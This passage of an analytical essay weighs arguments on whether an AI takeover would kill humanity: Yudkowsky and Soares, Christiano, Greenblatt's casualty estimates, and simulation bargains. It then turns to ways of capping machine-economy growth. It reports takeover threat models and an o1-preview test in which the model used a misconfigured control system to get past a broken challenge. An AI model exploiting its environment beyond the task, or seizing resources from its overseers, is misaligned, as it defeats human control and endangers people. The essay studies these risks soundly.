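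In his rough notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes that losing wages would lead humans to lose control. If humans own the machines, the income goes to humans. Competition gives a company reason to let its AIs make money without supervision, but no reason to let them keep it. Even if AIs earned wages, those wages would fall too, because AIs are easy to copy. Davidson therefore expects a few people to end up with power, rather than all humans losing it. He asks how the leaders of the largest countries and AI companies could lose control without noticing if they had honest AI advisers. He thinks this would probably require AIs that don't faithfully serve their owners. He guesses that all humans losing power to well-behaved AIs is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly behaved AIs.

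His point about ownership is convincing, but it gives most people little reassurance. A tenant farmer loses his field if a machine outbids him, whether the machine owns itself or belongs to a billionaire.

A different objection, in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show society sliding into disaster with hardly any opposition. He expects fear of advanced AI to provoke political movements and serious conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives, and these could slow, redirect or reverse its spread. There is plenty of historical precedent for such resistance, though he doesn't show that it would succeed. Its timing would matter, because workers lose the power to strike effectively once employers no longer need them.

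The fall in wages is the best-supported step in the argument. No economic law guarantees a living wage to people whose work machines can do for less, although no machine can yet do most people's jobs that cheaply. Whether low wages would lead to poverty depends on who owns the machines and how governments tax them, and economists can't predict either. Low wages are much less likely to lead to extinction, since nearly every owner and government would have to abandon everyone else, and the owners would also have to die out.

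Falling births could in theory finish crowding humans out, but only slowly. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be about half the size of the last. At that rate, a population of 8.3 billion would take about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years, to shrink to one person. People would have time to change course, provided they still controlled enough land to raise larger families.

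## Would powerful machines spare the Earth when space holds far more resources?

People could reverse a slow decline only if they still controlled the land. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people would lose all control to machines that were far cleverer and had no use for them.

Companies train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so nobody can be sure what goals a system will have. If a system became capable enough to take over industry, more matter and energy would help it achieve almost any goal. People are seldom the most efficient means to a goal, so a machine that didn't value them would have no reason to leave them room. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that in such a world "we tend to die as a side effect".

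A fast-growing machine economy could ruin the environment people depend on by covering farms with solar panels, filling the air with carbon dioxide or overheating the planet. Unlike human owners, the machines wouldn't need to eat or breathe there.

Soares gives another motive for killing people in *But why would the AI kill us?* People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might build a second that could threaten the first. The first might kill them deliberately to prevent this, but that seems avoidable. One reader replied that the machines could assign several AI guards to every person, using little energy compared with human bodies.

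### One part in two billion

Many people doubt that machines would bother with the Earth when space has so much more to offer. The share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6.4 × 10^6)² ÷ (4 × (1.5 × 10^11)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

The Earth's radius and its distance from the Sun imply that it receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Machines could surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement called a Dyson shell, and leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight while losing almost none of the energy.

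In a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replied that the machines would still give something up by leaving Earth its sunlight, even if the amount was small. Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. People couldn't buy the sunlight with their work either, since the machines could use that sunlight to produce more than people would.

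This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of the solar system is enough to protect us. Yudkowsky goes further and says that if an AI did care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. Keeping everyone's body running takes only about 800 gigawatts, one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But if the AI cares only slightly, how much it must give up matters a great deal, just as many people who would give $77 to strangers would never give half their wealth.

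He also considers whether an AI might be content with a few gigawatts. He thinks companies would regard such an AI as a failure and build a more ambitious one, and that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working successor to save itself effort. His example of ambition is OpenAI's o1-preview model. In a 2024 hacking test, the program it was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made the copy print the answer. This shows that training can produce great persistence at a set task, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want all the available sunlight.

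### The cost of waiting

Machines that left the Earth alone would permanently give up the sunlight that reaches it, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. They would also face a temporary delay, because the first factories, mines and launch sites are all on the Earth, and the machines would have to build more slowly or more carefully to keep it habitable.

If a machine economy started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, it would take about 44 years to use the Sun's whole output. If it paused for a year to protect the Earth, it would take 45. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so an owner who waited would lose roughly one part in five billion of the remaining sunlight.

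The delay would matter much more in a race. If economies doubled every year, one that paused for a year would be half the size of a rival that hadn't, for as long as both kept doubling. A month's pause would leave it about 6 per cent smaller, or half the size if economies doubled every month. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who answered Soares in the comments on his essay, guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would slow the machines by about a month. He thinks that if humanity died after an AI takeover, the most likely cause would be conflict between powerful AIs, in which a few days' lead could decide which of them gets most of the resources.

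Soares expects a single AI to win too quickly for a long fight over resources to develop. If he is right, the winner would have no rival forcing it to hurry. It might still take the Earth, but only if it put almost no value on people or was very impatient.

Sparing people also takes fewer resources than sparing the planet. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources the machines could eventually reach. Keeping people in a shelter would take less, and keeping only computer copies of their minds might take a trillionth. An AI with a very slight concern for humans might therefore boil the oceans and keep the survivors in shelters.

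### Would slight concern be enough?

Christiano argues that when sparing humans would require giving up so little, even a tiny preference for or against doing so would decide whether they survive. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $125. Human societies spend far more than that on preserving wild places, honouring gods that most of them don't believe in, and many other minor goals. He sees plenty of ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that made it.

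In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI's care would protect humans only if it cared in exactly the right way. One preference can distort another. People who love nature might still remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked having humans around might alter them to suit its taste. If it valued all animals nearly equally, it might build a paradise for nematode worms. In his exchange with Christiano, Soares accepted that an AI might well care a bit about something like humans, but he expected it to make an improved imitation and discard the originals.

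These examples show that slight concern could go badly wrong, but not how often it would, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples aren't predictions. Human treatment of other species is the nearest thing to evidence. Most people wish wild animals well, and some species survive only because people protect them, but people are still driving many others extinct, mostly because they want the land. Slight concern seems to work when acting on it requires little sacrifice, which is why it matters so much whether the machines would be in a race.

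### Promises and possible judges

An AI that cared nothing for people might still spare them if it thought someone would reward it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) suggests that if humans build a superintelligence that shares their values, they should run many simulations of worlds like ours. If an AI took over a simulated world and left its people in peace, the humans would give it ten real planets. An AI that had just taken over our world wouldn't know whether it was in one of these simulations.

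If p is the chance that it is, sparing people gains ten planets with probability p and costs one planet, the Earth, otherwise. For an AI that simply wants as many planets as possible, sparing people is worthwhile if:

10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11

A chance of just over 9 per cent would therefore be enough. Matolcsi thinks the offer would appeal even more to an AI that mainly wanted to survive.

In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Lucius Bushnaq objected that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to cancel out those run by humans. Matolcsi replied that the reward would take up most of the resources, and that humans who want to save the Earth would offer more than an AI that only wants more planets. Wei Dai doubted that anyone alive today can bind people in the far future to such a promise.

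Soares argued that there might be too few successful humans for the trade to work. His argument used the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. If success took 75 lucky coin flips in a row, there would be about 4 × 10^22 failed branches for each successful one. Even if the survivors gave up their whole universe, they could not offer one star for each failed branch. Matolcsi thinks humanity's chances are much better than that.

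Nobody can measure any of these probabilities, and the scheme works only on an AI that takes them seriously. The same is true of the hope that aliens might one day reward the machines for having kept us alive, which Greenblatt lists as a possible reason for restraint. Relying on either would be reckless, but both make it less certain that an indifferent AI would kill everyone.

A few open letters appeal to the machines directly. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) offers a hostile AI selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity. *Epistle to the Successor* argues that an AI would be unwise to destroy the living world before it knows what it might learn from it. Recreating humans later could take more resources than keeping them, and the recreated humans would have less reason to trust the AI. This is a reasonable argument for studying life before destroying it, but it offers little protection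 to most of the eight billion people alive, because a few thousand people, some nature reserves and a good set of records might hold most of the information.

### How many people might die in a takeover?

Greenblatt guesses that if AIs seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions, about half of the people then alive would die, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. He calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but shows how he reached the numbers.

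He starts with industrial growth, which he thinks would kill everyone if the AIs had no motive to prevent it. He puts the chance of at least a slight motive at 85 per cent, and the chance that a slight motive would fail, because of a race, impatience or plain neglect, at 20 per cent:

0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.7

So there is about a 70 per cent chance that the AIs would care slightly about people and that this would be enough to spare them. After allowing for AIs that care more than slightly or don't want rapid growth, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial growth would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone. He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because the AIs want to kill people or change them beyond recognition.

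The takeover itself could also be deadly, since weaker AIs might need to kill or threaten people to win. If industrial growth didn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Altogether, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the cases where humanity survives:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.5

The result depends mostly on the 85 per cent chance of at least slight concern. One reader who accepted Greenblatt's reasoning put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from industrial growth from about 70 per cent to about 10 per cent. The lower estimate is much closer to the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who write in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* that it is "overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone".

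Greenblatt doesn't think the difference should change what people do now, because a takeover would be a disaster even if everyone survived it.

### Must machines remake the Earth to suit themselves?

The philosopher Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen, who has developed and publicised Landry's ideas, believe that even an AI built to protect people would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. They call this process substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the material machines are made of, and it needs different conditions than living things do. For example, most machines would last longer in dry air without oxygen.

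In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen contrasts substrate-needs convergence with the more familiar idea of instrumental convergence, in which an AI deliberately gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. Substrate-needs convergence requires no plan. Suppose one type of smelter happens to leak a gas that slows rust. The machines near it last longer, so more of them remain to build the next factory, and smelters of that type spread and change the air. This resembles Dan Hendrycks's argument about selection among AIs, but in substrate-needs convergence, selection acts on every part and its surroundings as well as on an AI's goals.

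Landry and Ellen add that machines affect their surroundings in more ways than any control system could detect, predict and correct. Some of the effects it missed would help machines spread, and these would build up. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, concludes that a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem compatible with life is impossible in principle. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, predicts the end of all carbon-based life. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* doesn't say whether the theory is true, though its author became less sceptical while studying it.

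The bacteria that filled the air with oxygen showed that the process is possible, but the argument doesn't establish that control *must* fail. A control system doesn't have to predict every effect of every machine. A thermostat keeps a room warm regardless of why it's losing heat, and machines that monitored oxygen, temperature and rainfall could shut down whatever was changing them. Software also rarely changes by accident when it is copied, so selection would have less variation to act on.

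Time alone doesn't make failure certain either. If control had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing every year, it would probably fail within 700 years, and over a long enough period it would almost certainly fail. But if that yearly chance halved each century as the controllers learned from their mistakes, the chance that control would ever fail would be about 18 per cent. To prove that lasting control is impossible, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the yearly risk can't keep falling quickly enough. Their argument works better as a warning that a machine economy might need watching for as long as it exists.

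### What experts expect

The best-known survey of AI researchers dates from 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the survey's results with the opinions of an audience at Harvard University. The most recent expert panel, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, answered in May and June 2026. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since revised) gives the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, as of March 2026. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the question from the 2023 survey.

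| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by AI | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same question | median about 50% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | median 10% |
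| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% from all causes, about 3 points of it from AI |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment by AI | median 10% |

These answers aren't directly comparable. People could lose all power without dying, which would count in the first row but not in the expert panel's rows. A disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and still fall far short of extinction. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, so it was probably already more worried than most people. Nine-tenths of the AI models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, but this agreement means little because the models learned from much of the same writing.

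Individual experts differ far more than the medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists risk estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the risk is effectively zero. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that many knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. The experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. Unfamiliarity might explain some of the low estimates, but people who already fear AI are also more likely to study its dangers.

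Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that critics complain such scenarios distract from harm AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That is a fair concern about priorities, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high.

Most of the risk in the researchers' survey may be of disempowerment rather than death. If the median researcher's 5 per cent risk came entirely from AI takeovers, and a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction would be a little over 1 per cent.

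## What could keep machine growth within environmental limits?

People could overheat the planet with their machines even if they never lose control of them. An owner who builds another factory keeps the profit, but everyone bears the heat, emissions and lost habitat.

Suppose 100 owners of equal size share the world, and a new factory earns its owner $1 billion but does $3 billion of damage, spread evenly across all 100. The owner's share of the damage is only $30 million, so building makes sense. If all 100 owners build one, each earns $1 billion and bears $3 billion in damage.

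The American ecologist Garrett Hardin described this problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), using the example of herdsmen who each add cattle to a shared pasture until they ruin it. He proposed either private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Nobody can fence off the air, so limits on heat and carbon need mutual coercion. Hardin's main subject was human births, which he thought society would have to restrict, but birth rates have since halved, mostly without compulsion. Parents have their own reasons to keep their families small, but companies have no similar reason to limit the number of factories they build.

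### When users restrain themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can often avoid the tragedy of the commons. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter, which neighbours can easily check. Ostrom found eight conditions that the lasting systems tended to share, and a 2010 review by Michael Cox and colleagues, covering 91 studies, largely supported them.

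| Ostrom's condition | Would a machine economy meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Partly: power stations are easy to list, but nobody can shut a country out of the atmosphere |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes for land and water, but heat and carbon need a worldwide limit |
| Users help make the rules | Owners would, but people without machines might have no say |
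| Monitoring | Yes for large sites, less so for software |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Yes, until one owner becomes too strong to punish |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Doubtful between rival countries |
| Freedom to organise | Yes for governments |
| Small systems nested in larger ones | Yes, through national laws and treaties |

The table leaves out two advantages that Törbel had. Its farmers lived off the pasture they were protecting, whereas machines don't need living soil. The village also had centuries to adjust its rules, and its herd couldn't double every year.

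Having only a few owners would help limit machine growth. In the example above, an owner who suffered more than a third of the damage would choose not to build. But concentrated ownership would make it easier for a few people to dominate everyone else.

### Prices and caps

A tax on emissions makes owners pay for the damage they do to others. Under a cap, a government instead issues a fixed number of permits, and owners who can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to those who can't.

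In 2024 Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues combined evaluations of 21 carbon-pricing schemes and found that they had cut emissions by 5 to 21 per cent, or 4 to 15 per cent after correcting for researchers' tendency to publish striking results. These are substantial cuts given the low prices most schemes charged. But if a machine economy's emissions doubled every year, a 15 per cent cut would delay reaching any given level of emissions by only 12 weeks. A tax would have to keep rising to hold emissions steady, and nobody could know in advance how fast. A cap is safer because it fixes total emissions and lets the price adjust.

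Governments could cap heat in the same way. A limit of 200 terawatts of non-solar heat, enough to warm the Earth by about 0.3 degrees, would allow about 24,000 watts per person, ten times what people use now. Carl Shulman has suggested dividing permits to release this heat among countries, perhaps by population. If owners paid $10 for each megawatt-hour of heat, the permits would raise about $17.5 trillion a year, or $2,100 per person. Owners would also have a strong reason to build efficient machines, since the cap would allow ten times as many robots if each used 100 watts instead of 1,000. Solar farms would need permits too, for any extra sunlight that dark panels absorb.

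### Protected land and limits on copying

A cap on heat wouldn't stop anyone from covering a forest with solar panels, so wildlife would also need protected land. In 2022 governments agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. Two years later they had protected about 18 per cent of the land and 8 per cent of the sea. Even much larger reserves would leave room for machines. If half the land were off limits and Binder's thin solar film covered a tenth of the rest, the film would deliver about 300 terawatts, 15 times today's energy use.

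Shulman pointed out to 80,000 Hours that most of the sunlight reaching the Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica. Much of that area belongs to no country, so national reserves alone might simply push the machines out to sea.

Governments could also limit growth by licensing the factories that make robots, chips and power equipment. Inspectors could count those factories more easily than billions of robots. Software is harder to monitor. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, argue that society would have to monitor privately owned computers capable of running digital minds. They suggest using an AI inspector that reports any crime and then discards its memories of everything else. Such inspections might protect private information, but they would also give governments enormous power. Monitoring these computers may be unnecessary for environmental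 purposes, because a copied program uses almost no energy until it runs on a chip, and governments can limit chips and electricity.

### What the ozone treaty achieved

The best precedent for a worldwide limit is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other gases that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined, and use of the gases has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

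Limiting these gases was easier than limiting a machine economy would be, because only a few companies made most of them and soon found affordable substitutes. Rich countries also helped poorer ones pay for the change, and members restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out.

Even so, someone violated the Montreal Protocol's ban on the gas CFC-11. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the government cracked down. The treaty survived the roughly six years between the start of the cheating and its discovery, but a machine economy that doubled every year would grow 64-fold in that time.

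### The country that refuses

A country that openly refused to join an agreement would be a bigger problem than one that joined and secretly cheated. Binder argues that if one American state banned the robots, the factories would be built in a neighboring state, and if the United States gave them up while China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Shulman notes that countries that rejected nuclear power paid somewhat more for electricity but didn't lose the Cold War because of it, whereas a country without a machine economy might be unable to defend itself. He also expects some places to offer themselves as havens with few rules, as the United Arab Emirates has done to attract other industries.

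The table shows how fast the outputs of three countries would diverge if each started at 100. The clean economy doubles every two years, which is roughly Binder's estimate for an economy that runs on present-day solar, batteries and nuclear power.

| Years | No machine economy, 3% growth | Clean machine economy | Fossil-fuelled machine economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 141 | 200 |
| 2 | 106 | 200 | 400 |
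| 3 | 109 | 283 | 800 |
| 5 | 116 | 566 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 134 | 3,200 | 102,400 |

A fossil-fuelled machine economy that started at a tenth of the abstaining country's size would overtake it in three and a half years. Catching up later would also be difficult, since Binder notes that a two-year head start means four times the production. Shulman considers machines that double 12 times in a year, which would give a country with a one-year lead a 4,096-fold advantage.

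These numbers are a strong argument against one country restraining itself alone, but a weaker one against an agreement among the few countries that could build a machine economy, because each country's rivals would give up growth too. The table also exaggerates the early danger, because its figures are for machine economies that are fully automated from the start. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time, which would leave some time to negotiate.

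Shulman thinks the great powers could slow growth significantly if they agreed to limit one another's military advantage. They might settle for an economy that doubled every year instead of every month. He doubts they would slow it much further, partly because voters would want the cures for diseases that faster growth could bring.

### Could a country cheat in secret?

A large machine economy would be hard to hide. One that used a terawatt, a twentieth of humanity's present energy use, would need about 1,000 large nuclear reactors, 100,000 square kilometres of today's solar farms or 25,000 square kilometres of Binder's film. Satellites would detect any of these. If a country could hide a one-gigawatt machine economy among its ordinary factories, that economy would have to double ten times to reach a terawatt. Other countries would have up to ten years to notice if it doubled every year,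 but only ten months if it doubled every month.

Satellites are less useful for showing what a factory makes. A car plant that switched to making robots would look much the same from above, so inspectors would have to go inside. They would also have to watch for better software, which could speed up growth without any new construction.

Detecting cheating doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it. North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb four years later. Trade penalties would work best while a machine economy still needed foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. Once it could make everything itself, other countries would have little left to withhold. An agreement would therefore be much easier to enforce if countries made it before anyone had a self-sufficient machine economy.

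Bostrom and Shulman suggest that rivals might jointly build "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement permanently. They recognise that one side might hide a flaw in the design that the other couldn't find.

### Moving industry off the planet

Another option is to expand machine industry in space. Metzger (2016), in *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, argues that people can't expand industry even tenfold on the Earth's surface without doing great harm to ecosystems. Machines don't need the Earth as living things do, so they can work on the Moon or among the asteroids. He proposes building a lunar industry in stages by landing 12 to 42 tons of equipment over a few decades. At the International Space Station's cost of $360 million a ton, and with four tons launched for every ton landed, the equipment would cost between $17 billion and $60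 billion. The big space agencies could afford this, but Metzger calls the estimate very crude, and it leaves out the crewed base he thinks the machines would need for repairs.

Metzger also wants to beam solar power from space to the Earth. That power would still turn into heat when people used it, so a heat cap would have to count it just as it would count fusion power. At the 51 terawatts he expects humanity to need by 2100, the warming would be under 0.1 degrees. At a petawatt it would be about 1.5 degrees. He also suggests moving factories underground, which would spare habitats but not reduce the heat. Only work that stays in space avoids the heat limit, and computing is the most obvious choice because its products weigh nothing. Shulman likewise suggests moving energy-hungry computing off the planet to protect nature.

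### Data centres in orbit

Companies have begun to try this. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a refrigerator-sized satellite carrying an AI chip (Urbain, 2025, *Eyes turn to space to feed power-hungry data centers*). Google put its own AI hardware in orbit in October 2026, and on 25 November the US communications regulator authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites (The Straits Times, *US clears SpaceX to launch up to one million orbital data centre satellites*). SpaceX plans its first launch for the second half of 2027. Its licence requires 100,000 satellites by November 2035 and 500,000 by 2038 (Mathur, *Data centres in space?*). Amazon's rival satellite business has suggested that launching the full million could take centuries.

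The main attraction of putting data centers in orbit is sunlight. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that a solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as one at a good site on the ground. The main obstacle is the launch price, which Forethought puts at about $1,500 per kilogram and Michigan Public (2026) at about $1,000. Forethought calculates that a gigawatt of grid-connected computing on Earth costs $37.6 billion over five years. In orbit it would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Chips account for $25.6 billion of each total, so even launches at $50 per kilogram would save only about a fifth of the cost on Earth.

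SpaceX would have to fly each Starship rocket about ten times to bring launch costs down to $100 per kilogram. Forethought thinks orbital data centres are unlikely to matter much before 2030 but could provide much of the new computing in the following decade.

Heat is a smaller obstacle than people often assume. In a vacuum there is no air or water to carry it away, so a satellite has to radiate it:

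P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power radiated, A is the radiating area and T is the temperature in kelvins. σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10^−8, and ε measures how well the surface radiates, about 0.9 for a good coating. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* gives each satellite a two-sided radiator of 110 square metres and up to 250 kilowatts of peak power. At 60 degrees Celsius, the two sides would radiate about 140 kilowatts in total. Radiating all 250 kilowatts would require a temperature of about 113 degrees, so the chips must either tolerate hot coolant or usually draw much less than peak power. Forethought expects cooling equipment to make up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost.

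Data centres would be harder to repair in orbit. Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won’t Be In Space Anytime Soon* notes that when Meta trained one of its AI models on Earth, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Radiation in orbit would add to such failures, and no technician could replace a dead chip. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of the computing would be lost each year, which would require about 40 per cent more launches and supporting equipment.

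SpaceX's plan would also burden the atmosphere. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) reports that a Starship can carry at most 60 of the company's next internet satellites, each of which should last about five years. If the data-centre satellites were similar, keeping a million in orbit would take about nine launches a day. Old satellites would burn up on their way down. In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues found metals from spacecraft in about a tenth of the sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere, and nobody knows what a much larger amount would do.

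A million satellites would have at most 250 gigawatts of power, more than four times what all data centres use today. If a machine economy used 20 terawatts and doubled every year, moving 250 gigawatts of that demand into space would offset about a week's growth. Mines, smelters and factories would have to move there too, which is why Metzger wants industry that can reproduce itself in space.

Success in space would create a new commons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space but leaves unclear who may mine an asteroid. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to space resources could soon dwarf those without it, and want further agreements to prevent a race.

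### If machines have moral status

Limiting the number of machines would raise an ethical problem if some of them, unlike smelters, had feelings and interests of their own. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. If the energy that supports one person for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. A simple utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, would give the energy to the machines even if people died out.

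Less extreme principles also cause problems. If digital minds could copy themselves freely and each had a right to the same basic income as a person, the payment would soon fall below what a person needs to live on. If each had a vote, they could outvote humanity. To prevent either outcome, people would have to favour their own kind or restrict the machines' reproduction, and most people would consider such restrictions a serious violation if governments imposed them on humans.

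Shulman and Bostrom propose asking what rules we would accept if humans had the same abilities as machines. If anyone could pour garden waste into a reactor and produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Similar rules for machines would be based on how fast they can multiply rather than what they are made of. Permits would work better than bonds for environmental limits because they cap the number of machines, and each machine gives off heat even if it can pay for its own needs.

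*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the paper it responds to mixes up two problems. One is that many ordinary minds might together outweigh humanity, and the other is that a single mind might have a stronger claim than any human. Limits on copying deal only with the first problem.

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. The machines would lose almost nothing, and people could still be far richer than they are now, provided the total includes the resources of space. On Earth alone, 0.01 per cent of the sunlight is about 17 terawatts, slightly less than humanity uses today, and 0.01 per cent of the land is about the size of Northern Ireland. People could therefore live well under this compromise only if the machines took nearly all of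 their share from beyond the Earth.
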